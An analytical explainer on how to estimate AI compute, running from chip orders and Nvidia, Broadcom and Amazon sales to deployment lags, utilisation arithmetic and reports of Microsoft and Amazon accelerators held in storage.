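# Verifying AI compute demand: stored chips, data centre construction and the gap between ordered and used capacity

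## The stages between ordering an AI chip and using it

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are processors specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Forecasters usually estimate the supply from chip sales, company spending and announced data centres. But companies may not start using a chip until months after they buy it, and news outlets reported on this gap in October 2026.

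On 28 October Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, 2026). A few days earlier Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on a podcast that Amazon had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and a good part of it for 2028, according to a Chinese write-up (凤凰网, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求*, 2026). But that same week TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relayed a Business Insider story, based on internal emails, that Amazon expected about $3 billion of Nvidia hardware a month and was storing some of it in warehouses because it lacked the electricity to run it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had complained of much the same problem a year earlier (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*).

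Chips can sit in storage during a shortage because the shortage is of chips that are installed, powered and ready for customers to use. Rental prices are consistent with this. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, another Chinese account of the Amazon emails, by 龙, put the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B200 at $6.01, about 40% above its January low. This is an on-demand price from outside the largest clouds, so it covers only part of the market, but it is hard to reconcile with a glut of working chips.

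The total number of AI chips and its growth rate are key factors in the field's ability to do research and to train and deploy models, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI. Forecasters who count delivered chips as working ones will expect progress too early. They may also wrongly forecast a slump if they mistake a stockpile of stored chips for a lack of customers.

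### Owners, units and watts

Accelerators arrive at a data centre already mounted in servers. The servers sit in racks, tall cabinets that share power, cooling and network connections. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were the four largest owners of AI compute at the end of 2025, with Google first because of its own TPUs. Some lists of hyperscalers also include Oracle. Neoclouds are newer, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and CoreWeave is the largest of them.

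Chip owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and Epoch AI's companion database, *AI Chip Owners*, lists those chips under the cloud companies that own them. Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. Adding up the capacity each company claims therefore counts some chips twice.

Since one accelerator may do several times the work of another, analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia model most widely used in 2023 and 2024:

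H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that don't support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses 16-bit figures instead. Both figures come from specification sheets and give a chip's maximum speed, so two chips with the same rating may perform quite differently on a real job.

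AI capacity can also be measured in electrical power, but power figures can refer to different things. A chip's rated power is roughly the most it can draw continuously. IT power also includes the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch AI estimates that it is roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside. A million hypothetical chips rated at one kilowatt each would have a combined rating of one gigawatt, but the site would draw about two. "A gigawatt of AI" could therefore mean a million of these chips or about half a million, depending on whether it refers to rated power or facility power.

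### From order to computation

Between the order and the first useful calculation a chip passes through nine stages, and different people can see each one.

| Stage | Who can see it | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Buyer and vendor | Total commitments in company filings; press reports of large deals |
| Vendor revenue | Vendor | Quarterly sales, with few customers named |
| Delivery to a server assembler | Vendor and assembler | Little beyond the revenue figures |
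| Receipt by the buyer | Assembler and buyer | Capital spending in dollars, mixed with other equipment |
| Storage | Buyer and warehouse | Leaks and executives' remarks |
| Installation | Site operator | Occasional announcements |
| Power-on | Site operator and electricity supplier | Some capacity figures, usually in megawatts |
| Allocation to a user | Cloud company and customer | Contract values; claims of being "sold out" |
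| Computation | The user and, in part, the cloud company | Scattered samples |

Companies commit to buildings well before they commit to chips. Jassy said that Amazon invests in a data centre building about two years ahead, but in servers and network equipment only a few months ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that Moody's, the credit rating agency, counted $662 billion of data centre leases that five hyperscalers, including Oracle, had signed but that had not yet begun. None of that was on their balance sheets. Landlords have yet to hand over the space, so the total does not measure compute.

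The best public numbers come from the vendors, and they measure an early stage in the sequence. Nvidia and its rivals book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which may be the firm that assembles the servers. In that case, the company that will run the chips may not have received any of them when the revenue is booked. Epoch AI bases its estimates mainly on this revenue. The estimates exclude the vendors' unsold stock and are fairly uncertain, with the upper bound of most 90% intervals about twice the lower bound.

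When a buyer receives chips, the purchase appears in its capital spending. Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and about three quarters of it went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). That is about $34 billion, but it includes ordinary processors as well as accelerators and reflects higher memory prices, so dividing it by the price of a GPU does not give a chip count.

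The timing of payments also makes it harder to infer chip use from spending. Amazon used to pay for equipment after installing it, 龙 writes, but now takes ownership of some racks before they reach a data centre. That change moves spending earlier without putting more chips into use. Spending can also fall below forecasts for reasons unrelated to demand. Bishop (2026) notes in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Microsoft had forecast spending of more than $50 billion for the quarter. Hood said the lower figure reflected delays in capacity that other companies were due to deliver.

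Storage is the hardest stage to observe from outside a company. The closest item in its accounts is construction in progress, which covers assets it has paid for but not yet put into service, but this combines buildings and equipment. The reporting on Amazon relied on leaked emails.

According to Epoch AI, installation takes weeks or months after delivery. It also requires a finished building with electricity and cooling, ready for racks, which builders call a powered shell or "warm shell". "I don't have warm shells to plug into," Nadella said, in a remark that the investor Tunguz dates to October 2025. The Amazon emails describe sites with room for more racks but too little power to turn them on. Microsoft said it added 24 data centres in the September quarter, but that number doesn't show how many chips were running in them by the end of September.

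Then someone has to get the use of the chip. Here the order of the stages can break down, because a cloud company may promise capacity long before it exists. If Amazon buys servers a few months ahead and has already sold much of 2028, then customers have reserved chips that Amazon has probably not ordered. "Sold out" in Jassy's sense covers promises as well as running machines. (It also falls short of 100%, since he said that Amazon always holds some capacity back for customers who rent on demand.)

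A customer can reserve a chip and leave it idle, which only measuring the last stage, computation, would reveal. Published figures on utilisation are sparse. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reported that Cast AI found average GPU utilisation of 5% in the cloud clusters it examined. Those were businesses' clusters on rented clouds, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for a laboratory training a large model.

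### From delivered chips to compute in use

Most of this reduces to one line of arithmetic:

compute in use = chips delivered × share running × allocation rate × utilisation

The share running is the fraction of delivered chips that have power and can take work. The allocation rate is the fraction of these running chips that someone has reserved or rented. Utilisation is the fraction of time that allocated chips spend computing. The first term can be measured in chips or in H100-equivalents without changing the other terms.

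Suppose a cloud company has received 1,000,000 chips. It has 70% of them running, customers have reserved 90% of those, and the reserved chips compute half the time. The company's chips then do the work of 315,000 chips computing around the clock (1,000,000 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5).

Four accurate reports on this company could give different chip counts. Sales records would show a million chips, while the people who run the sites would count 700,000 running. The sales department would say customers have taken 630,000, and activity logs would show 315,000 in use. Reported percentages could also seem to conflict, since on the same day 30% of the company's chips are not yet running, 90% of the running chips are sold, and half of the sold chips are idle.

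Each fraction must be a share of the chips left after the previous stage. An engineer who measured activity across all 700,000 running chips, reserved or not, would report utilisation of 45%. That figure already accounts for the unreserved chips, so multiplying it by the 90% allocation rate would subtract them twice and give 283,500 instead of the correct 315,000.

Growth by itself pushes down the share running. Imagine that the total of chips ever delivered doubles every year, and that each chip needs six months from delivery to its first day of work. The chips running today are the ones that had arrived six months ago, and their share of today's total is

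share running = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(−6 ÷ 12) ≈ 71%

If the lag falls to three months, the share of chips in service rises to 84%. If deliveries stop, it reaches 100% within the lag, as the last chips delivered go into service. A company with nearly a third of its chips offline could therefore be selling every hour of computing it can power, or it could have bought too many chips. A forecaster needs to know the lag, and whether it is getting longer, before drawing conclusions from a photograph of a full warehouse.

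### Three meanings of "demand"

Much of the argument over whether AI demand is real comes from people using the word for different things.

Demand sometimes means orders placed. At the end of September 2026 Microsoft had $677 billion of commercial sales under contract but not yet delivered, up 73% in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). But the same need can produce two orders, as when an AI laboratory signs up for cloud capacity and the cloud company then orders racks to supply it.

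Customers' spending on current use is far smaller than the value of outstanding contracts. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, took in $33.2 billion in the same quarter, up 48%. Microsoft had never published the quarterly figure before. The outstanding contracts are worth about twenty times that, but the comparison is loose because they also cover other commercial products, and Azure does plenty of non-AI work.

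Even payment for compute does not prove that it was used. Herrera reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that the company has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft compute between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much it uses. Spread evenly, that is nearly $7 billion a year.

The third meaning is use the buyer expects later. Jassy thinks nearly all existing business software will make deep use of AI models in five to seven years, but that running those models still costs about ten times too much for that to happen. Some of the $220 billion Amazon is spending this year depends on his being right about both. He said a company that finds it does not need to fill a data centre will not buy the servers for it. If he is wrong, Amazon can still hold back in this way on an empty building, but it has already bought the racks in the warehouse.

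## Counting the chips sold

Nvidia chips account for more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, but the company rarely discloses how many it has sold. It does report revenue every quarter, and a forecaster can estimate chip sales from that. The weakest part of the estimate is the price of a chip, which Nvidia doesn't publish.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's data centre revenue includes both computing and networking, the switches and cables that connect chips. Epoch AI excludes networking, which leaves the 80% to 85% of data centre revenue that has come from computing in recent years. About $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in computing revenue in 2024 came from software and cloud rental, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware sales make up 95% to 99% of computing revenue.

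The next step is to split the hardware revenue by chip generation. Nvidia sold mostly Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) in 2023 and 2024, moved to Blackwell (the B200 and B300) in 2025, and has now started shipping Rubin. It doesn't consistently break down sales by chip, but its executives give clues when they present results. For example, they said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of computing revenue in the next quarter.

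Dividing each generation's revenue by an average price gives the number of chips. Most Blackwell chips ship in racks of 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a rack of B200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while analysts at the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. But some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to the companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Nvidia earns $33,000 to $42,000 for each B200 in a rack system (a GB200), a range it calls "somewhat unprincipled". It assumes $38,000 to $49,000 for the B300 version (the GB300), which has more memory.

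Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, attributes $20 billion of the quarter's revenue to Vera Rubin, the system built around the Rubin chip. The remaining $87.6 billion of data centre revenue is less than the $89.0 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for the previous quarter, before it booked any Rubin sales, so all of the growth came from Vera Rubin.

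The table applies the remaining steps to the $87.6 billion, using the middle of each range and treating all the hardware as GB300s. A GB300 can perform about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre revenue without Rubin | $107.6 billion − $20 billion | $87.6 billion |
| Remove networking | Computing is 82.5% of revenue | $72.3 billion |
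| Remove software and cloud | Hardware is 97% of computing | $70.1 billion |
| Divide by price | $43,200 per chip | 1.62 million chips |
| Convert | 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip | 4.1 million H100-equivalents |

Rubin chips need a separate price assumption. If the same fractions apply to Rubin's $20 billion, about $16 billion was for computing hardware. That would be 320,000 chips at an assumed $50,000 each, or 200,000 at $80,000, and would bring the quarter's total to between 1.8 million and 1.9 million chips.

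The computing share and the price ranges are for 2025, and memory has become more expensive since. The count also depends on the product mix. If half of the $70.1 billion had been spent on GB200s, the count without Rubin would be 1.75 million instead of 1.62 million.

Epoch AI handles this uncertainty with Monte Carlo sampling, which draws a random value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the chip count, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the central 90% of results give the interval. In the worked quarter, setting every input to its most extreme value would give a range of 1.36 million to 1.94 million chips. Independent errors rarely all push the count in the same direction, so if each input's range is a 90% interval, the combined interval is narrower, at about 1.42 million to 1.85 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty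 about the price.

The intervals in Epoch AI's published data vary a lot in width relative to the estimates. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates 791,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 676,000 to 930,000. For the TPU v6e, a new Google chip that quarter, it estimates 40,000, with an interval of 16,000 to 72,000. Adding up many quarters doesn't necessarily cancel the errors, because an assumed price that is too high for one quarter is probably too high for the next.

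### A test against Nvidia's own count

In a rare public count of shipments late in 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China.

Huang counted each Blackwell die, a separate piece of silicon, as a GPU, which gave him 6 million. Each Blackwell package, the unit most people would call a chip, contains two dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips in the usual sense. Multiplying the 6 million by the computing power of a whole package would give twice the correct total for Blackwell.

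Epoch AI compared these numbers with its own model:

| Generation | Model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but probably not the Blackwell one. Huang's Blackwell figure was 6 million dies, equivalent to 3 million chips. The 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million.

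The model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. The 300,000 extra Hopper chips represent about $9 billion at $30,000 each. That would buy about 230,000 Blackwell chips at the middle of the model's price ranges, or half of the shortfall. However, Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's comments on the 2025 split between the two generations were fairly specific.

The Blackwell prices may also be too high. With the same revenue, the estimate would reach 3 million chips if the average price fell from about $39,000 to $33,000. Epoch AI priced all Blackwell chips as parts of GB200 and GB300 systems, but some customers bought standalone B200s or the weaker B100, which cost less. The model's share of the more expensive GB300s may also be too high. If B100s explain much of the gap, Nvidia sold more chips than the model estimates, but with less computing power per chip.

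The Hopper result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI attributed about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper. Press reports put H100 prices at $20,000 to $25,000 by late 2024. Epoch AI used $25,000 to $32,000 for that year, partly because some of the revenue came from complete servers and partly because of Huang's volume figure. That figure therefore influenced the estimate it was used to test. Epoch AI's notes on Blackwell prices mention no such adjustment, so the Blackwell error of about 15% is a better guide to how far off the method can be for a new generation, as Rubin is now.

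### Which company bought them

Nvidia's largest customers are the hyperscalers, but it doesn't usually name them when it reports sales. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements through 2025 that large cloud providers, as a group, brought in about half of data centre revenue. Epoch AI assumes this share includes purchases made through server manufacturers, since few hyperscalers buy everything directly.

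Analysts' estimates divide the group's share among its members. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company. Data centres made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so Microsoft's 19% of the total works out to about 21% of data centre sales. Epoch AI also adjusts for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay, which give them slightly more chips per dollar than other buyers. The research firm Omdia counted chips for 2024 and also put Microsoft far ahead, with 485,000 against Meta's 224,000.

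Epoch AI checks its estimates against capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of about 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, just as Meta was spending much more on AI. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon, because both spend heavily on data centres for their own chips and Amazon's capital spending also pays for retail warehouses.

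These shares go out of date quickly. secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's November filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), lists $60.1 billion of data centre revenue under "Hyperscale" and $47.5 billion under AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Hyperscale was therefore 56% of the total. Revenue from the other group had nearly tripled in a year while the total had roughly doubled, which implies that Hyperscale's share was about 69% a year earlier. Epoch AI assigned a little over 55% to its five hyperscalers for 2025. Nvidia's category probably covers more companies than Epoch AI's, so the two percentages shouldn't go into the same time series.

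The rest of Nvidia's sales are even harder to attribute to specific buyers. Epoch AI uses sales of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to estimate what Chinese companies bought, and data centre capacity to estimate what Elon Musk's AI company xAI owns. It puts most of the remainder in a category called "Other", for which it has no comprehensive breakdown.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

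Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue, but that includes networking products and chips for other customers. Epoch AI starts with the roughly $20 billion of AI chip revenue in Broadcom's 2025 financial year and counts 65% of it, or $13 billion, as sales of custom AI processors. It estimates that Google accounted for about $12 billion of those sales.

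There is no reported price to divide this by, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. Google would pay $10,000 for it at a margin of 50%, and about $14,300 at 65%. The assumed margin alone could therefore change the estimated chip count by more than 40%. Epoch AI assumed a price of $12,000, which is close to two outside estimates, but a third put it at $8,000. Epoch AI must also guess how many TPUs of each version Broadcom made, since the cheapest version cost Google a fraction of the TPUv7's price.

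Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses this method to estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. Total computing power doubled in one quarter while the number of chips rose about 65%, because Google was moving to more powerful versions. Google may not own all of these TPUs. Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google through 2025, but Broadcom planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

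Amazon's Trainium chips come from its own design subsidiary, so there is no supplier's revenue figure to start from. Early in January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It had counted about a million at two large sites, mainly from satellite images and Amazon's statements, and scaled up by guessing what share of all Trainium2s those sites held. In a note in its data from late January, Epoch AI said it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million.

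On 5 February Amazon said that 1.4 million chips had "landed", which could mean they had been delivered or were already working. The published estimate had been 1.8 times too high because an error in the assumed share carried through to the total. Monte Carlo sampling can't protect against this kind of error if the input ranges are wrong. Epoch AI now relies on Amazon's figure and leaves out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence, so it may count too few chips.

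### Unsold stock and supply commitments

A count based on Nvidia's revenue includes chips that are still with server assemblers, but not Nvidia's own unsold stock. The TPU estimate counts chips that Broadcom has manufactured, while the Trainium estimate is based on chips that Amazon says have arrived. A global total therefore combines chips counted at slightly different stages.

A booked sale may also be unpaid. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed $63.1 billion owed by customers, or about 60 days of sales. Its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gave a figure of 51 days for January. Customers may be taking longer to pay, or Nvidia may be delivering more of its hardware late in the quarter.

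The July report also shows inventory of $31.6 billion, up from $15.0 billion a year earlier (a figure in the Nvidia commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha). Sales had grown nearly as fast, so the increase does not necessarily mean that unsold chips were piling up. Relative to the cost of the goods Nvidia sold each quarter, inventory rose from about 15 weeks' worth to 17.

Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI lists $8.8 billion of that as finished goods, another $8.8 billion as partly made products, and $3.8 billion as raw materials. If finished goods made up the same share in July, they would have covered about seven weeks of sales. Not all of the inventory is for AI chips, and Nvidia values it at production cost. With a gross margin of 75%, a dollar of inventory sells for about four dollars, so dividing inventory by the selling price of a chip would miss three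 quarters of the chips.

Inventory is most useful for forecasting the next quarter. A chip takes roughly two to three months to manufacture, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells most finished and nearly finished products within about one quarter. Trade restrictions can delay or prevent these sales. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers it was not yet allowed to supply. Earlier that year, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip made for China, after new US export rules cut off its market.

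Nvidia's supply commitments, which are its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, cover production further ahead and have grown much faster than its sales. They stood at $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha, and at $95.2 billion in January 2026. They had reached $279 billion by July and $390 billion by October, secwatch.observer reports. Nvidia's cost of sales was about $15 billion in the October 2025 quarter and $29 billion a year later, so its commitments went from covering about ten months of production to more than three years, at each quarter's rate.

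Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments to suppliers is good evidence of what it expects, since it will lose money if it has ordered too much. It is much weaker evidence of what customers will buy, because these commitments don't oblige customers to take the finished chips. A forecaster also can't convert the $390 billion into a number of chips. Memory alone accounted for $160 billion of commitments in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, and higher memory prices raise the total without adding any chips. Shilov reports a larger figure of $540 billion, but it combines commitments to suppliers with commitments to customers, so it is even less suitable as a measure of future sales.

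### How fast sold compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October 2026 it found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both figures can be true, mainly because they cover different periods.

Quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, Epoch AI says, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The 3.3-fold estimate includes that year and the 2.5-fold estimate doesn't. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 averages out at

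(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The word "capacity" is also confusing because it suggests the total of all chips in existence, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales. When sales growth slows, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while. The table shows this with the same growth rates, setting the computing power sold in 2022 at 1 and ignoring older chips.

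| Year | Sold in the year | Sold to date | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2023 | 6 | 7 | 7.0-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |

The last row matches Epoch AI's finding in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. A forecaster who starts from today's total should therefore assume growth of about 2.6-fold a year. Over two years, that rate multiplies capacity by 6.8, compared with 10.9 at 3.3-fold a year.

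The table also suggests why Epoch AI can ignore chips that owners have retired. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up less than 5% of the total at the end of 2026, so retiring all of them would barely change the result.

Revenue is a poor substitute for these growth rates. Nvidia's data centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, but newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, an H100 cost about $25,600 in 2025, while a GB300 costs about $17,300 per H100-equivalent. Price rises, by contrast, increase revenue without adding computing power, and Shilov reports that Nvidia is revising its pricing for its next financial year because of higher costs.

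It is too early to tell whether growth is slowing further. Epoch AI found some signs of a slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which first sold in the quarter after Epoch's data ended. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But the forecast quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%.

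## Checking claims that chips are sitting in storage

Nvidia's sales figures don't show the deployment lag, which is the time between when a vendor delivers a chip and when the chip is ready to use. Some critics of the AI industry think this lag has grown so long that a large share of the chips Nvidia has sold are now sitting in warehouses. One of them, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron, complains in *where are all the data centers*, on his site Where's Your Ed At, that hyperscalers don't disclose how much capacity they have available. The evidence comes instead from executives' remarks, leaked documents and one line in company accounts.

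### Microsoft's 2.2 million installed chips

According to 龙, Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft might have chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. A chief executive has little reason to invent such a problem, so some chips were probably waiting, but he didn't say how many. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Forecasts Show Data Center Crunch Persisting Into 2026* (2025) cited people familiar with Microsoft's internal forecasts, who said that many of its US data centre regions were short of physical space or servers. The regions short of servers are unlikely to have had many in storage.

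In August 2026, the Guardian reported from internal documents that Microsoft had about 2.2 million accelerators installed. Avdeev (2026) explains in *Баланс не сходится*, a Russian account of the investigation, how the newspaper compared this figure with Microsoft's data centre capacity. Microsoft's reports indicated that it had added 5 gigawatts during its AI expansion, and a 2024 internal presentation put its existing capacity at another 5 gigawatts. If all 10 gigawatts served AI, they would have room for about 6.4 million accelerators. Other evidence put Microsoft's 2024 AI capacity at only 1.23 gigawatts, which together with the added 5 gigawatts would have room for about 4 million.

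Those are estimates of how many chips would fill the buildings, not how many Microsoft bought. The gap of 1.8 million to 4.2 million chips could therefore be chips in storage, chips that Microsoft never ordered because it uses the buildings for other work, or a mix of both.

Microsoft rejected the estimates as inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). A representative said the company uses many kinds of chips and other equipment, Avdeev writes, but Microsoft didn't identify a specific error in the calculation.

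The 10-gigawatt comparison probably counted a lot of ordinary cloud capacity as AI capacity. Bloomberg reported in September that Microsoft had about 12 gigawatts of capacity, but that only about 2 gigawatts was "centered on AI-specific chips" (quoted in Zitron, 2026, *Where're All The AI Chips?*). Zitron accuses Microsoft of misleading investors and reporters by boasting about gigawatts that mostly held no AI chips. Alistair Speirs, an infrastructure expert, gave a more innocent explanation in the same Bloomberg article, saying that newer AI tools also need many servers with ordinary processors. Even if Zitron is right, it doesn't follow that Microsoft had bought chips to fill those gigawatts.

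Zitron worked on the Guardian's investigation, so his figures and the newspaper's count come from the same source. He says the 2.2 million chips amounted to 1.993 gigawatts and about $50 billion of hardware, or about $23,000 per chip. That price is plausible for the mix he describes, which was mostly H100s and H200s with "a decent amount" of GB200s and GB300s. At the time he couldn't establish whether the data included chips set aside for OpenAI.

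### Which two gigawatts?

Zitron's 1.993 gigawatts and Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts look like two confirmations of the same fact. Whether they are depends on what each figure measures.

Zitron's total comes to 0.91 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia rates an H100 or H200 at 0.7 kilowatts and a Blackwell chip in a rack system at 1.2 to 1.4. The internal documents showed fewer than half a million Blackwells installed, so the table below assumes half a million and treats all the other chips as H100s or H200s. It estimates the power of the whole site as twice the rated power of the chips, which is Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

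| Power measured | 1.7 million H100s and H200s | 0.5 million Blackwells | Total | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips' rated power | 1.19 GW | 0.65 GW | 1.84 GW | 0.84 kW |
| Whole site | 2.38 GW | 1.30 GW | 3.68 GW | 1.67 kW |

Zitron's figure of 1.993 gigawatts is 8% above the first total and about half of the second, so it is probably close to a sum of chip ratings. If it covered whole sites, the average chip would have a rating of about 0.45 kilowatts. Nearly the entire fleet would have to be A100s, the 0.4-kilowatt model that preceded the H100, but Zitron describes a fleet of mostly newer chips.

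The Guardian's two comparisons used a different measure, about 1.56 kilowatts per chip (10 ÷ 6.4 and 6.23 ÷ 4), which is close to the whole-site figure. On that basis, the 2.2 million installed chips take up 3.4 gigawatts.

This changes how much of Microsoft's capacity appears to serve AI. If the 12 gigawatts refers to whole sites, the 2.2 million chips use nearly a third of it, compared with a sixth by Bloomberg's numbers. But if Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts also refers to whole sites, that is enough for only about 1.2 million chips of this mix, and the two reports conflict.

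### The missing Blackwells

The count of Blackwells is better evidence of storage because the Guardian compared it with Nvidia's sales rather than the size of buildings. Avdeev reports that Microsoft should have had about a million Blackwells, based on Nvidia's public statements, but had installed fewer than half of them. More than 500,000 chips were unaccounted for, which would be worth over $20 billion at roughly $40,000 each.

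Some of the chips may have been in data centres for OpenAI that the documents left out, and others may still have been with server assemblers. A count from May could also differ a good deal from one made in July. Microsoft acknowledged in May that Fairwater, its largest US AI project, wasn't running yet, but eWeek reports that the first Fairwater facility in Wisconsin became fully operational in June.

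Sources inside Microsoft also told the reporters that the company's total number of AI chips had hardly changed in a year. This is the investigation's most damaging claim, because Microsoft was spending heavily on equipment the whole time. The total could have stayed flat without chips piling up in storage if Microsoft was removing old accelerators about as fast as it installed new ones. Its computing power would still have risen, because a GB300 can do the work of 2.5 H100s. Microsoft told investors in July that it had added another gigawatt in the quarter and had quickly turned new Azure capacity into revenue. Azure grew 43% over the year, although some of that growth came from non-AI work and from capacity Microsoft rents from neoclouds.

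The spending totals also lend some support to Zitron's side. Microsoft has spent about $280 billion on land, buildings and AI computing infrastructure since 2022, according to Avdeev, and $50 billion of installed accelerators is less than a fifth of that. Buildings, networking and ordinary servers must explain much of the difference, but no public breakdown shows how much.

### Amazon's early racks

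The Amazon emails that Business Insider obtained, dated August 2026, describe chips that were arriving rather than chips already installed. Amazon calls taking ownership of racks early "Early Rack Receipt". *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) reports that one email projected about $5 billion of GB300 racks for August and $3 billion a month after that "for the foreseeable future". At least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting the incoming racks into data centres.

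TechSpot reports that an Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice". In a fuller version of the reply, reported by SecurityDog (2026) in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*, the spokesperson confirmed that Amazon regularly keeps finished hardware near its sites but denied that the company as a whole lacked a workable path for installing it. The denial doesn't contradict the email, which described one team's position in August.

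TechRadar's *Microsoft just got its hands on 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips* gives an estimate of around $3 million for a rack of 72 chips. At that price, Amazon would be receiving about 1,000 racks, or 72,000 chips, for $3 billion a month, after 120,000 in August.

Deliveries of 72,000 chips a month would be close to the rate at which Amazon says it will install them. Fierce Network's *AWS massively upsizes its Nvidia GPU order* reports that Amazon's cloud division plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, in addition to more than a million from 2026 onwards. Two million over two years is about 83,000 a month. But if Amazon's plan counts each die as a GPU, as Huang did, and its future chips also have two dies, Amazon would install only about 42,000 chips a month, and the excess deliveries would pile up.

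The change in procedure may explain why the August figure was so large. In the month a company starts taking racks earlier, it receives its normal delivery plus some racks it would otherwise have taken later. At $3 billion a month, an extra $2 billion is about 20 days of deliveries. The emails don't confirm this, but if it is right, the August figure partly reflects racks changing ownership earlier rather than an extra order.

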